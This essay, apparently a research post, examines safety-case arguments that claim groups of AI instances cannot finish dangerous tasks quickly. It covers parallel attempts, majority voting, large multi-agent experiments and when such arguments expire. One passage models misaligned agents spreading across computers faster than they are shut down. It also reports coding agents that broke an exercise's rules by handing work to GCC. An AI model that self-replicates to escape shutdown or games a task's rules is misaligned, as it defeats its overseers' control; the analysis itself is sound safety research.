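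Amodei's statements are forecasts by the head of a company that sells AI, and none of them measures how quickly a particular bottleneck weakened. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) is a more useful starting point for an assessor. In its economic model, three quantities determine how far AI can accelerate a field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. An assessor could use such a model to ask how strong the bottleneck is in a given field and whether it is weakening.

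### Whether a model could find the new plan

A defender of P3 can point out that people did the reorganising in all of these cases. Computer scientists found the fast way to calculate running totals, and Google's researchers designed speculative decoding, although the guessing and checking now run automatically. Governments and companies rearranged the vaccine work. In the compiler project, the agents did the programming, but Carlini saw how to divide the kernel. Replanning may be a separate skill, and a model that lacks it would have to follow the slow plan. A review of the compiler's code by Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers and programming languages, offers some support for this view. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design more important.

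The compiler project is weak evidence that the agents could not have found the solution. Carlini used no lead agent and set up no process for managing the overall goals. Each agent usually took the next most obvious problem, so none was assigned to consider whether the work could be divided differently. The agents did get around one obstacle. They could not produce start-up code small enough for Linux's 32-kilobyte limit on one family of processors, so their compiler passes that part to GCC. Carlini calls this cheating, and it did break the rules of the exercise, but it would not matter to a group that only wanted a working kernel.

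The defence is strongest when the safety case concerns a model acting without human help over a few months. It is much weaker for misuse, because a skilled person can supply the plan and have the instances carry it out. Once somebody has found a faster plan, others can also reuse it. The running-totals method, for example, has been in textbooks for decades, and a model that could never have invented it can still apply it. If Amodei is right that developers fix most known weaknesses within months, a test result showing poor replanning will soon be out of date.

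Finding a new plan also takes time, which the developer may be able to count. If a group needs 30 days to discover a plan with a 40-day chain, it takes 70 days and misses a 60-day deadline. This helps the developer only if the 60 days start when the group begins to think about the problem. If someone prepares the plan in advance, discovery uses none of the 60 days. The group can also try several plans in parallel, so it needn't know beforehand which one is best.

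### What faster plans cost

Most of these methods save time by doing more work. For eight numbers, the fast method for running totals needs 2.4 times as many additions as adding them in order. Speculation wastes every step that began from a wrong guess, and manufacturing doses during a trial can waste a warehouse full of them if the trial fails. A developer might therefore argue that the people the safety case is about lack the resources for the faster plan.

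That argument needs a budget as an explicit premise, as the original one needs a deadline. It may work against a single person with an ordinary account whose spending the developer can limit. It is less promising against a company, a state, or anyone who has stolen the model and has large computing resources. The compiler cost just under $20,000 over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which Carlini describes as a fraction of what it would have cost him to do the work himself. The amount of extra work can also be small. In the two-step example, 10% more work cut the time by 40%.

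### Dependencies that survive every known plan

Nobody has managed to shorten certain chains, such as the repeated squaring in Rivest's time-lock puzzle. When many capable people have had a reason to look for a shortcut and none has found one, their failure is evidence for P3, but it only covers known plans.

Sometimes a proof covers the unknown plans too. The total for the eighth day depends on all eight numbers. Adding two numbers can at most double how many of the original figures a result depends on, so a result can depend on at most two of them after one round, four after two rounds and eight after three. Any plan built from such additions therefore needs at least three rounds. This gives the developer a bound that no reorganisation can break, but it is much lower than the seven steps of the original chain. For a million numbers, it guarantees only 20 rounds. The proof also assumes that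 the workers add two numbers at a time, so the bound would not hold for a machine that added four at once.

Vaccine trials have a more substantial minimum duration. Participants in Moderna's large trial received their two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted infections only from 14 days after the second. Those 42 days were the same for every participant, so overlapping stages or recruiting more people could not reduce them. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. That would have left less than three weeks for everything else, including the earlier trials and the wait for infections. Besides faster paperwork, approval that fast would have required a different standard of evidence, such as antibody levels instead of a count of infections.

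A developer could defend a bound based on the 42 days if the goal is to show that this two-dose vaccine prevents disease. If the goal is only a vaccine that probably works, one dose and a blood test may be enough, which lowers the minimum again. Whether every plan must include a dependency therefore depends on how narrowly the safety case defines the goal, and someone who wants to cause harm need not adopt the developer's definition.

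## Trying many routes at once and checking each step

If a developer has found a minimum time that no plan can shorten, that limits how soon a group can finish, but not how likely it is to finish. The safety case therefore also needs P4, the premise that more instances help only by saving time. Amdahl's law can't support P4, because its derivation assumes that every step succeeds on the first attempt.

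A group can improve its chance of success without changing the plan. It can attempt the whole task many times and keep an attempt that works, or it can have several instances do each step and compare their answers.

### Many attempts at the whole task

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p, and N instances make one attempt each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

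1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Clymer and colleagues used the same formula for the risk from many subsystems. If p is one in a thousand, ten attempts have a 1% chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand have a 63% chance. An evaluator who ran the test ten times would usually see ten failures and might report that the model can't do the task. Even 300 failures out of 300 attempts would be compatible with a p of almost 1%, and at that rate a thousand attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success.

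A defender of P4 can answer that the thousand attempts only save time, because one instance could make them one after another. If each attempt takes 40 days, a single instance would need about 110 years to make them all. No deployment window lasts that long, so the group can do something within the window that a single instance almost certainly can't. The 1/f ceiling doesn't prevent this, because failed attempts are not part of the serial chain.

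Copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, however. Suppose there is a 70% chance that all attempts share a fatal error, such as a false belief about how the target system works. Then no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 30%. To keep the average p at one in a thousand, let each attempt succeed one time in 300 when there is no shared error:

| Attempts | Chance of success, independent attempts | With a 70% chance of a shared fatal error |
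|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 29% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 30% |

The columns barely differ at ten attempts but differ greatly at a thousand, so a developer can't learn from a small test how much the attempts have in common. A figure of 30% is also not reassuring when the harm is severe.

### How soon the first attempt succeeds

Attempts at the same task can take very different times when luck plays a part. One programmer looking for the cause of a crash opens the right file first, and another opens it last. Suppose each attempt takes a fixed time a, plus a search whose length is random with a mean of m. If the search is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted, its length follows an exponential distribution. N independent searches have N times the chance of ending each day, so the first success comes after an average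 of

a + m/N

With a = 20 days and m = 380 days, one attempt takes 400 days on average, the same as the billing project. With 38 attempts running at once, the first success comes after 30 days on average, and with 1,000 it comes after 20.4 days. However many attempts run at once, the first success can't come in less than 20 days.

This is Amdahl's formula with f = a/(a + m), or 0.05. A developer would not get that value from a diagram of the work. If each step of an attempt needs the result of the one before, the diagram gives f = 1, which would mean that more instances are useless. The group gains because some attempts happen to have short chains, not because it shortens the chain in any attempt, so the shortest workable route sets the limit. A developer who has timed a few typical attempts knows little about that route. In this example, the fastest of ten test runs would take 58 days on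 average, almost three times the true minimum.

The gain from parallel attempts depends on how much their completion times vary. If every attempt took exactly 400 days, a thousand attempts would finish no sooner than one. Extra attempts also can't meet a deadline that even the fastest possible attempt on any route would miss. To rely on this, the developer needs a minimum time that covers every route, including those that one instance would almost never find.

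### Checking each step by vote

Repeating the whole of a long task is a wasteful way to overcome errors. An instance that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step chain without error only 0.004% of the time. A group would need about 107,000 independent attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success.

Five instances can reach almost the same chance together by all doing each step and accepting the majority's answer before starting the next. A step then fails only if at least three of the five are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 steps when their errors are independent. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to 99%. For the agent in Liang's 100-step example, the same method would raise the chance of success from 0.6% to 89%.

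Voting doesn't speed up the chain, because although five instances do each step at the same time, the next step still has to wait for the result. Even if the minimum completion time is correct, the developer could still be wrong to conclude that the model can't do the task.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading language models usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more. For each move, the researchers' system, MAKER, makes fresh calls to a language model until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Each call includes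 only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discards badly formatted or unusually long answers, which the researchers found often came from confused reasoning. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for reasoning, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The mathematics explains why so few votes were enough. If an instance is right with probability p and all its errors go to one rival answer, which is the worst case, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

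pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, so the system would have a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four votes would raise that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment a lead of three was enough, because the model's error rate was closer to one in a thousand.

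Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a multi-agent system solving a problem that no single agent can solve. But they supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step, so the experiment tested whether instances can carry out a plan, not whether they can make one. The instances also had no tools, and a model that could run code could solve the puzzle with a short program. The researchers accept that some important problems may not divide into steps this small, or that nobody may be able to find the division. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers when agents divide the problem themselves.

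How much these qualifications matter for a safety case depends on who might misuse the model. A skilled person can supply a strategy and a list of steps, as the researchers did. With such a user, a proxy task in which one instance works through a long plan alone would greatly underestimate what the model can do when a few copies check its work.

### What large groups have achieved

Experiments with larger groups of agents often increase the total computing power too. A better result may therefore come from the number of agents or from the extra thinking, which one agent could also do if it had longer.

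*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest range of group sizes. Its agents have no leader. Each one reads what the others have done, announces which piece of work it will take, completes and checks it, and merges it into a shared codebase. The groups had six hours, without internet access, to write a program that behaves like an existing one. On five very hard projects, the average share of tests passed was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The researchers also ran 1,024 agents on one of the projects, the document converter pandoc, where the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

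Part of this gain is speed. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent was still below that level after two hours. The group was therefore at least four times as fast, with 128 times as many agents. Zhan and colleagues did not run the single agent beyond six hours, so nobody knows whether it would eventually have reached 55%. The experiment shows that more agents get more done before a deadline, which is what matters to a safety case with a deadline, but it doesn't test P4 directly.

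*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. When the single agent was given as many output tokens as the organisation used, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain across 12 benchmarks. Making eight independent attempts and selecting one also gave similar average scores. The researchers calculated that the organisation took about a third as long as the single agent and just over half as long as the independent attempts.

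These results partly support P4, since one agent with more time could get most of the group's gain. But they also show that a short test of one instance can underestimate the model. The group's advantage also depended on training. The same set-up lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, so a developer who tested an untrained group would have concluded that groups don't help.

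By far the largest group worked on a single problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running at once solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents concluded that it can, if a smooth force acts on the fluid. They reached this answer 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had worked for the whole 88 hours, one agent would have needed about a century to work the same number of hours.

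The case shows that a developer can run a coordinated group of 10,000 agents for days on one task. It does not show that 10,000 were necessary, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a smaller group on the same problem. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem without viscosity, and the company then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also replaced the model with a better one partway through, and its staff passed useful ideas between groups.

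The company published both a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared them and found that the Lean version does not faithfully translate the written one. For example, to estimate the maximum size of a certain function, the written proof uses four additional derivatives and the Lean version uses five, which gives a weaker estimate. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and take no position on whether the written argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and the company says its models may have found two different proofs. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous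 problem* reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger result. For the question of what large groups can do, it is enough that the theorem holds, whichever text proves it.

Other evidence concerns computing power alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, cite a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models completed more steps of cyberattack scenarios as their token budget grew, with roughly the same gain for each doubling. They also cite a similar curve from OpenAI for mathematics problems, but note that OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the extra computing power went into more agents or longer thinking. A developer can't use either curve to predict the effect of adding agents.

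| Evidence | What changed | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, software | Number of agents, with computing power rising too | 1,024 on one project, 128 on five |
| Zarov and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Number of agents, with tokens held equal | 9 |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Nothing systematically | About 10,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyberattack scenarios | Token budget only | Not a test of group size |

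### A threshold in the number of agents

Crawley and Tanaka use a mathematical model to show how a small test could miss a danger that appears only in larger groups. In the model, misaligned agents try to gain access to computers and start more agents there. In each round, the group loses a fraction μ of its members, for instance because somebody shuts them down. A successful attempt adds an average of κ new agents for each agent that took part.

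If each agent tries alone and succeeds with probability q, the group grows when κ × q is greater than μ. The number of agents makes no difference, because a group a hundred times as large gains and loses a hundred times as many members. If all N agents instead work together on one attempt, its chance of success p(N) can rise with N, and the group grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Starting from a tested group of 16, the researchers assume that

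p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₆) × (N/16)^(−β)

Here p₁₆ is the chance that the group of 16 succeeds, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the size at which the group begins to grow:

N_crit = 16 × [(1 − p₁₆) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, p₁₆ is 10%, μ/κ is 20% and β is 0.035. The expression in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 29, so the threshold is about 463 agents. A group of 16 loses members faster than it gains them and looks safe, but a group of 500 of the same agents would grow. This can happen even when the gain from working together is small. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the chance of success only from 10% to 12.2%.

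The figure of 463 is an illustration. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and say that it doesn't establish whether any present group is near a threshold. They also consider cases where useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents. In one, doubling the group increases useful work by about 65%, and the threshold rises to 1,714. In another, useful work levels off as the group approaches several thousand agents. The threshold is then 550, but if β is below about 0.026, there is no threshold and no group of any size grows. In a third, agents in large groups interfere with one another, and only groups of between 761 and 2,610 agents grow. This version applies only if congestion is unavoidable, and as with coordination costs, a large group can usually avoid it by leaving some agents idle or splitting up.

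The model's result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size, as it would if the agents found a common way into a very large supply of computers. If a success instead added a fixed number of agents, a large enough group would lose more agents than it gained, so growth would stop. The second is that the share of agents lost doesn't depend on the group's size, although a large group may be easier to notice.

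The other assumption is that the chance of success approaches 100% as the group grows, which rules out a shared fatal error. If such an error had an 85% chance of occurring, success could never exceed 15%, and with the other values unchanged, no group would reach the required 20%. If the chance were 70%, and the curve had the same value and slope at 16 agents, the threshold would rise from 463 agents to about 1,300. Measurements up to 16 agents would hardly distinguish these cases.

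The available data don't settle the value of β either. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with one, four and sixteen agents. On a test of writing working exploits for known software vulnerabilities, β came out between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol did. In the example, those two values give thresholds of about 1,780 and 88. They warn that each fit uses only three group sizes and that many other curves would fit equally well. The test also uses a different task from the one in the mathematical model.

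So the number 463 deserves little confidence, but the argument behind it assumes only that the chance of success keeps rising with group size and that some level of success is dangerous. If both are true, a safe result for a small group doesn't show that a larger one is safe. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka report that the company's published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, about 600 times fewer.

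### Errors that every instance shares

A developer might reply that copies of one model tend to fail together, so extra attempts and votes add less than the formulas suggest. This especially affects voting. In the 1,000-step example, if there is a one in a thousand chance at each step that all five instances make the same mistake, the chance of completing the chain falls from 99% to 36%, and adding more voters doesn't help.

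The million-step experiment contains evidence both for and against this reply. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice, and it was never wrong both times on the same move. This is consistent with independence, but the sample was too small to reveal rare shared errors. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than we would expect if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The remaining correlation was too weak to cause any wrong moves, though the moves in this puzzle are short and very similar.

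A group can also work to avoid shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question for different instances or using different models. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI encouraged groups to try different approaches, and suggested that some try to prove that the fluid always stays smooth while others try to prove the opposite. If every copy of the model had been inclined to believe that the fluid stays smooth, that division would have kept the belief from ruining every attempt.

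A developer who relies on shared errors therefore has to identify one that persists when people change the prompts, the tools and the mix of models. Showing that copies often agree is not enough. An error that persistent would mean that no instance can do some necessary step, so the developer would be arguing from inability at that step rather than from a serial bottleneck.

### Goals where nobody can check for success

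A thousand attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one worked. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* explains that an AI model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but Lean accepts only arguments in which every step follows. A person then has to confirm that the code states the right problem. Good tests give a software project a similar advantage.

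Without such a check, most of the gain disappears. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a group has to choose blindly, its chance of picking the right one is still one in a thousand. An imperfect check recovers part of the gain. If the check passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones, then out of a thousand attempts it would pass, on average, one correct attempt and ten wrong ones. A group that could act on only one of these would have about a one in eleven chance of picking the correct one.

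Whether that protects anyone depends on the consequences of a wrong choice. A group that can try all eleven doesn't need a better check. But if the first failure would alert a defender or use up materials that are hard to replace, the group may get only one try. This reply therefore works best for goals that end in a single visible action, and much less well for goals that a group can attempt repeatedly without being noticed. It also does nothing against voting on each step, which can make one attempt reliable without any test of the final result.

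Checking can also bring a serial bottleneck back. AI instances might propose a thousand vaccine designs in a day, but finding out which ones prevent disease requires vaccinating people and waiting. Running all the trials at once would take no longer than running one, but with trials as large as Moderna's it would require 30 million participants. A smaller test, such as measuring antibodies in a few dozen people per design, could eliminate most of the candidates before the full trials. A developer who argues that the final check limits the number of attempts therefore also has to consider which easier checks a group could run first.

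## Bounds that delay harm without preventing it

Suppose a developer has answered all of these objections by showing that the serial steps really are serial, that no other plan avoids them, and that extra attempts don't help. The developer then knows that no group can finish the task in less than f × T₁. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on P5 and P6. P5 is the premise that the task is dangerous only if someone finishes it by a deadline D shorter than f × T₁. P6 is the premise that all of this stays true throughout the deployment window.

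### From a ratio to a date

A ceiling on speedup is a ratio, but people suffer harm on particular dates. With f = 0.05, no group can be more than 20 times as fast as one instance. That sounds strict, but what it allows depends on how long one instance would need:

| Time for one instance (T₁) | Minimum completion time with f = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 year | 18 days |
| 10 years | 6 months |
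| 100 years | 5 years |

Suppose the safety case for the ten-year task covers one year. A developer who tests single instances will correctly find that they can't finish in that time, but 19 instances working in parallel can, because they need 0.5 + 9.5/19 = 1 year. This is a 10-fold speedup, so the 20-fold ceiling still holds. Whenever the window is longer than f × T₁ but shorter than T₁, enough instances can finish a task within it that one instance can't.

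The billing project takes at least 80 days and the deadline is 60, so P5 holds on paper. But unless the deadline actually stops the work, the new system will be running on day 80, and the extra instances will have brought the harm forward by 320 days compared with a single instance.

### Where a deadline could come from

The easiest way to check a deadline is to ask what changes the day after it. Sometimes an event outside the task removes most or all of the task's value. A bid for a contract is worthless once the tender has closed, and a vaccine against this winter's flu strain is much less useful in spring. A group that can't finish before such an event achieves little or nothing by finishing later, so a bound on time does prevent the outcome.

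But many products keep their value. A mathematical proof, a design or a working program is as good next year as it is today. A delayed vaccine trial is a mixed case because the vaccine comes too late for people who catch the disease in the meantime, but everyone vaccinated afterwards gets the same protection. If the dangerous product keeps its value, there is no deadline and P5 is false. A limit on speed directly addresses the harm only where the pace itself is the danger, as with the thresholds some AI companies state as rates of progress.

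A developer might instead set D at 60 days because somebody would notice the work and stop it by then. Even if they would, this argument relies on monitoring, so it is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, not an inability argument. The developer then needs evidence that the monitoring works, including for a stolen copy of the model. A deadline based on the evaluators' budget, for example because they could afford only a 60-day test, has no bearing on danger.

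Even a real deadline may be uncertain. Suppose the company needs a new billing system only if its supplier doesn't repair the old one first. Repairs take 60 days on average, and the repair is equally likely to come on any given day, however long the company has already waited. The chance that the old system is still broken after t days is then

e^(−t/60)

A thousand instances raise the chance that the finished system still matters from 0.13% (finishing on day 400) to 26% (finishing on day 80), even though they finish 20 days after the average repair date. D therefore has to be the last date on which finishing could do harm, because an average or typical date is too early.

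Whether the company can meet the deadline also depends on when the 60 days start. Suppose they start when new tax rules that the billing system has to follow are published. If the company can complete two of the four stages of the records move beforehand, only 40 days of the chain are left when the rules appear, and a large enough group meets the deadline. A developer who counts all 80 days is assuming that none of the chain is completed before the rules are published.

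### How many projects, and how soon

The minimum completion time applies to each project separately. A thousand instances working on one billing system finish it in about 80 days. If they split into ten teams of 100, they finish ten systems in about 83 days. Smaller teams do even better if some instances can write modules while another moves the records:

| Arrangement of 1,000 instances | Projects finished | Days by Amdahl's formula | Days if module writing overlaps with the records move |
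|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team of 1,000 | 1 | 80.3 | 80 |
| 10 teams of 100 | 10 | 83.2 | 80 |
| 200 teams of 5 | 200 | 144 | 80 |
| 1,000 single instances | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

With full overlap, the same thousand instances produce 200 systems by the day a single large team would have produced one. Over a longer period they can complete up to 1,000/400 = 2.5 projects a day, and this rate doesn't depend on f.

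If the harm is a single event that nobody can repeat or reverse, only the first completion matters and the 80 days are the right number. If the harm grows with each completion, the bound limits only when it begins. A safety case's objectives may depend on both when the harm begins and how much follows. In the illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. To meet that objective, a developer has to consider every project that users could complete in a year.

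An uncertain deadline also offers less protection when there are more projects. Suppose the ten teams work for ten companies, each waiting for a different supplier to repair its old system. After 83 days, each company has a 25% chance of still needing the new system. If the repairs are independent, the chance that at least one company still needs it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

### When the deployment window ends

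For Clymer and colleagues, a safety case shows that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment window is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They would require a reassessment before a developer extends the window, just as operators in other industries have to renew their certificates.

A short window can make such a claim true without making anyone safer. If the window is 60 days, a developer can correctly say that no group will finish the billing system within it, because the work takes at least 80 days. On day 60 the developer asks for another 60 days, and a reviewer who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. But a group that began on day 1 has already completed three of the four stages, and it will finish 20 days into the second window. The reviewer therefore has to count from the earliest date somebody could have started, rather than from the start of the new window.

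A risk threshold set for each window also has to shrink as the window gets shorter, because a 0.1% risk in each 60-day window adds up to about 0.6% over a year. Buhl and colleagues avoid this by stating the risk per year.

Withdrawing the model on day 60 would stop the group only if nobody else could finish the job. By then only the last stage is left, and the company's own staff or another model might complete it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a similar problem, in which one model's work does harm only months or years later, when a successor is in use.

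A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been released or stolen. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which covers machines such as self-driving vehicles, includes disposal among the changes a safety case should prepare for, because every system eventually has to retire. Released weights, however, never have to be retired. Someone can run them in ten years on cheaper hardware, so every finite minimum completion time eventually passes. A bound on time can therefore prevent harm from an openly released model only if an outside event makes the finished product worthless.

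A faster successor shortens T₁, and with it the minimum completion time, even if f stays the same.

### What people can do with the time

Delay is still useful if somebody uses the time to respond. Guidance on protecting nuclear sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier, and treats barriers as a way to give guards time to respond. Only the delay after the first detection helps the guards, and detection isn't complete until somebody has assessed the alarm and established that the cause is malicious. Similarly, if somebody recognises a dangerous 80-day AI project on day 50, only 30 days are left to stop it.

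A developer who wants credit for the delay should therefore show that detecting the work and responding to it would together take less time than f × T₁. The group may be too small to notice. In the billing project, five instances can reach the 80-day minimum if their work overlaps, and a provider running millions of instances could easily overlook five. Slow work by a single team in a few accounts may also look like ordinary use until it is nearly finished.

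Repairing a weakness protects against groups that nobody has detected, as when a software supplier fixes a fault for all its customers. But somebody has to know about the fault, and the customers have to install the repair. The 80 days then help in proportion to how many customers install it in time, which the developer can estimate from past repairs.

A delay longer than the interval between tests can also give the developer time to reassess the model. According to the external review, Google DeepMind's scheming case covers "immediate successors" within four months. If DeepMind tested its models every four months and a dangerous project took at least six, at least one test would take place during the project, leaving two months or more to act on the result. An 80-day project could begin and end between two tests. The difference between a minimum of 80 days and one of 180 therefore matters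 to an assessor in practice, even if neither delay prevents the harm.

All of these benefits depend on someone acting, so they belong in the safety case as claims about monitoring, repair and testing, each with its own evidence. The bound contributes only one number to these claims, the time available.

### Safety cases that expire

Several proposals for AI safety cases already include updates or an end date. Buhl and colleagues suggest stating how long a case is valid, for example two years, and updating it regularly or after triggers such as a new way to bypass the model's safeguards. Developers would also track whether the case's estimates prove accurate in use. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously and to revoke certificates when new evidence invalidates the original case. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025)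 recognise that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess risks throughout a model's life and update their risk management as capabilities improve.

To support this work, Lee and colleagues propose a tool that would update the safety case after each round of design or testing, another that would help reviewers check whether the controls still work, and a registry of the versions that had passed. They also point out that a company that builds a product on another firm's language model may not know when that model changes. For a serial-fraction bound, an unannounced update could halve T₁ while the safety case still listed the old value.

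The parts of a risk pathway that don't involve AI may also become easier over time, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns. If half of the 80-day chain is spent waiting for an old records system, faster machines at the records office shorten the chain without any change to the AI model.

Most of these updates respond to a change. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case write that without a defined way to keep it valid, a safety case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings evolve. But a bound on time can expire even when nothing changes. If the model, the billing task and the records office all stay as they were on the day of the review, a group that started on day 1 still finishes on day 80. A safety case that relies on a minimum completion time therefore also needs a fixed expiry date.

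To calculate the expiry date, the developer adds the minimum completion time to the latest day on which they can show that nobody had started the project. For a new model, the count usually starts on the day somebody outside the test team gets access. If the minimum completion time is 80 days, the safety case expires on day 80. If monitoring on day 60 showed convincingly that nobody was working on the project, the developer could move the expiry date to day 140. Without such evidence, the date stays at day 80 however many reviews take place. If a response takes 40 days, the developer needs to detect any project by day 40 to complete the response by day 80.

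The wording of the claim should make clear that the bound only delays harm. The external reviewers noticed that DeepMind describes its model as "almost certainly incapable" in its paper's abstract but uses the stronger "could not" in the formal claim. Both phrases are too strong for an argument about speed, because most readers will take them to mean that the harm won't happen. A better form is "not before this date, under these conditions". For the billing project, the claim would be that no group using the model can finish before day 80. This assumes that nobody started before day 1, that the records have to move in four consecutive stages, and that each stage takes at least 20 days. Anyone can check those conditions and see when the claim has failed, as happened when a programmer solved Rivest's time-lock puzzle 15 years early. After day 80, the developer needs a different argument, such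 as evidence that monitoring would catch the project or that the finished system could no longer do harm.

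## The dispute over bottlenecks in automated AI research

Automated AI research is the clearest case in which the pace of progress is itself the danger. If AI systems did most of the research behind their successors, several years of progress might happen in one, and regulators, safety researchers and competing companies would have less time to respond. Skeptics often argue that some part of the research won't speed up and will hold back the rest. Their opponents have published quantitative replies, so this dispute is a good way to see how well such arguments hold up.

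### Newman's 1%

In April 2025, forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. For the underlying forecast, they first estimate how long each advance would take human researchers without AI tools or more computing power. Going from an AI system that beats the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better would take 19 years, and reaching AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task would take another 95. They then estimate that AI would speed up this work 25-fold at the start of the first stage, 250-fold at the start of the second and 2,000-fold by the end. At the two starting rates, the first stage would take about nine months and the second less than five months.

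Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. In an example he gave in the comments, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI helps enormously with 150, moderately with 40 and hardly at all with ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100-fold, even if everything else takes no time. Newman thinks some activities will inevitably be harder to automate than others, because the work ranges from cleaning data to managing training runs and testing safety.

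The forecasters had already answered this kind of objection. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. If the chosen experiments teach three times as much, researchers need to run only a third as many, so running experiments takes less time too and the overall speedup can exceed the factor of two that Amdahl's law seems to allow. In effect, the forecasters were denying P3, the premise that every group must do the same work. Newman answered that AI research has too many different activities for skill at one to compensate for all the others, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

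The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied more directly that the AI researchers in the scenario are 30 times as fast as humans as well as 30 times as numerous. Even if the last 1% of the work gains nothing from extra workers, each worker does it 30 times as fast, so the ceiling on the speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. (The actual speedup would be lower, about 700-fold if the other 99% gets the full benefit of 900 times as much labour.) Greenblatt also expected that a company could often move more workers to a bottleneck.

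The company can move workers to the bottleneck because Newman's 1% is the share of the work that AI doesn't accelerate, not a serial fraction. Nothing in the example requires the steps in that share to happen in order. If the ten activities consisted of a thousand separate reviews of training data, a thousand people could do them at once. Newman's ceiling therefore depends on the company not hiring.

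Newman replied that speed and numbers don't help with a task that AI does badly. Many very fast researchers who choose poor experiments might not be worth much. Greenblatt pointed out that AI 2027 rules this out by definition, since its "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher. On that definition, AI reaches the milestone only when its weakest skill is good enough, and afterwards no human task is left to slow the work down.

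Newman accepted this. He had taken the milestone to mean skill at a narrower set of research tasks. In a follow-up post, he withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone, and instead questioned how long AI would take to get there. He still found the highest speedups hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

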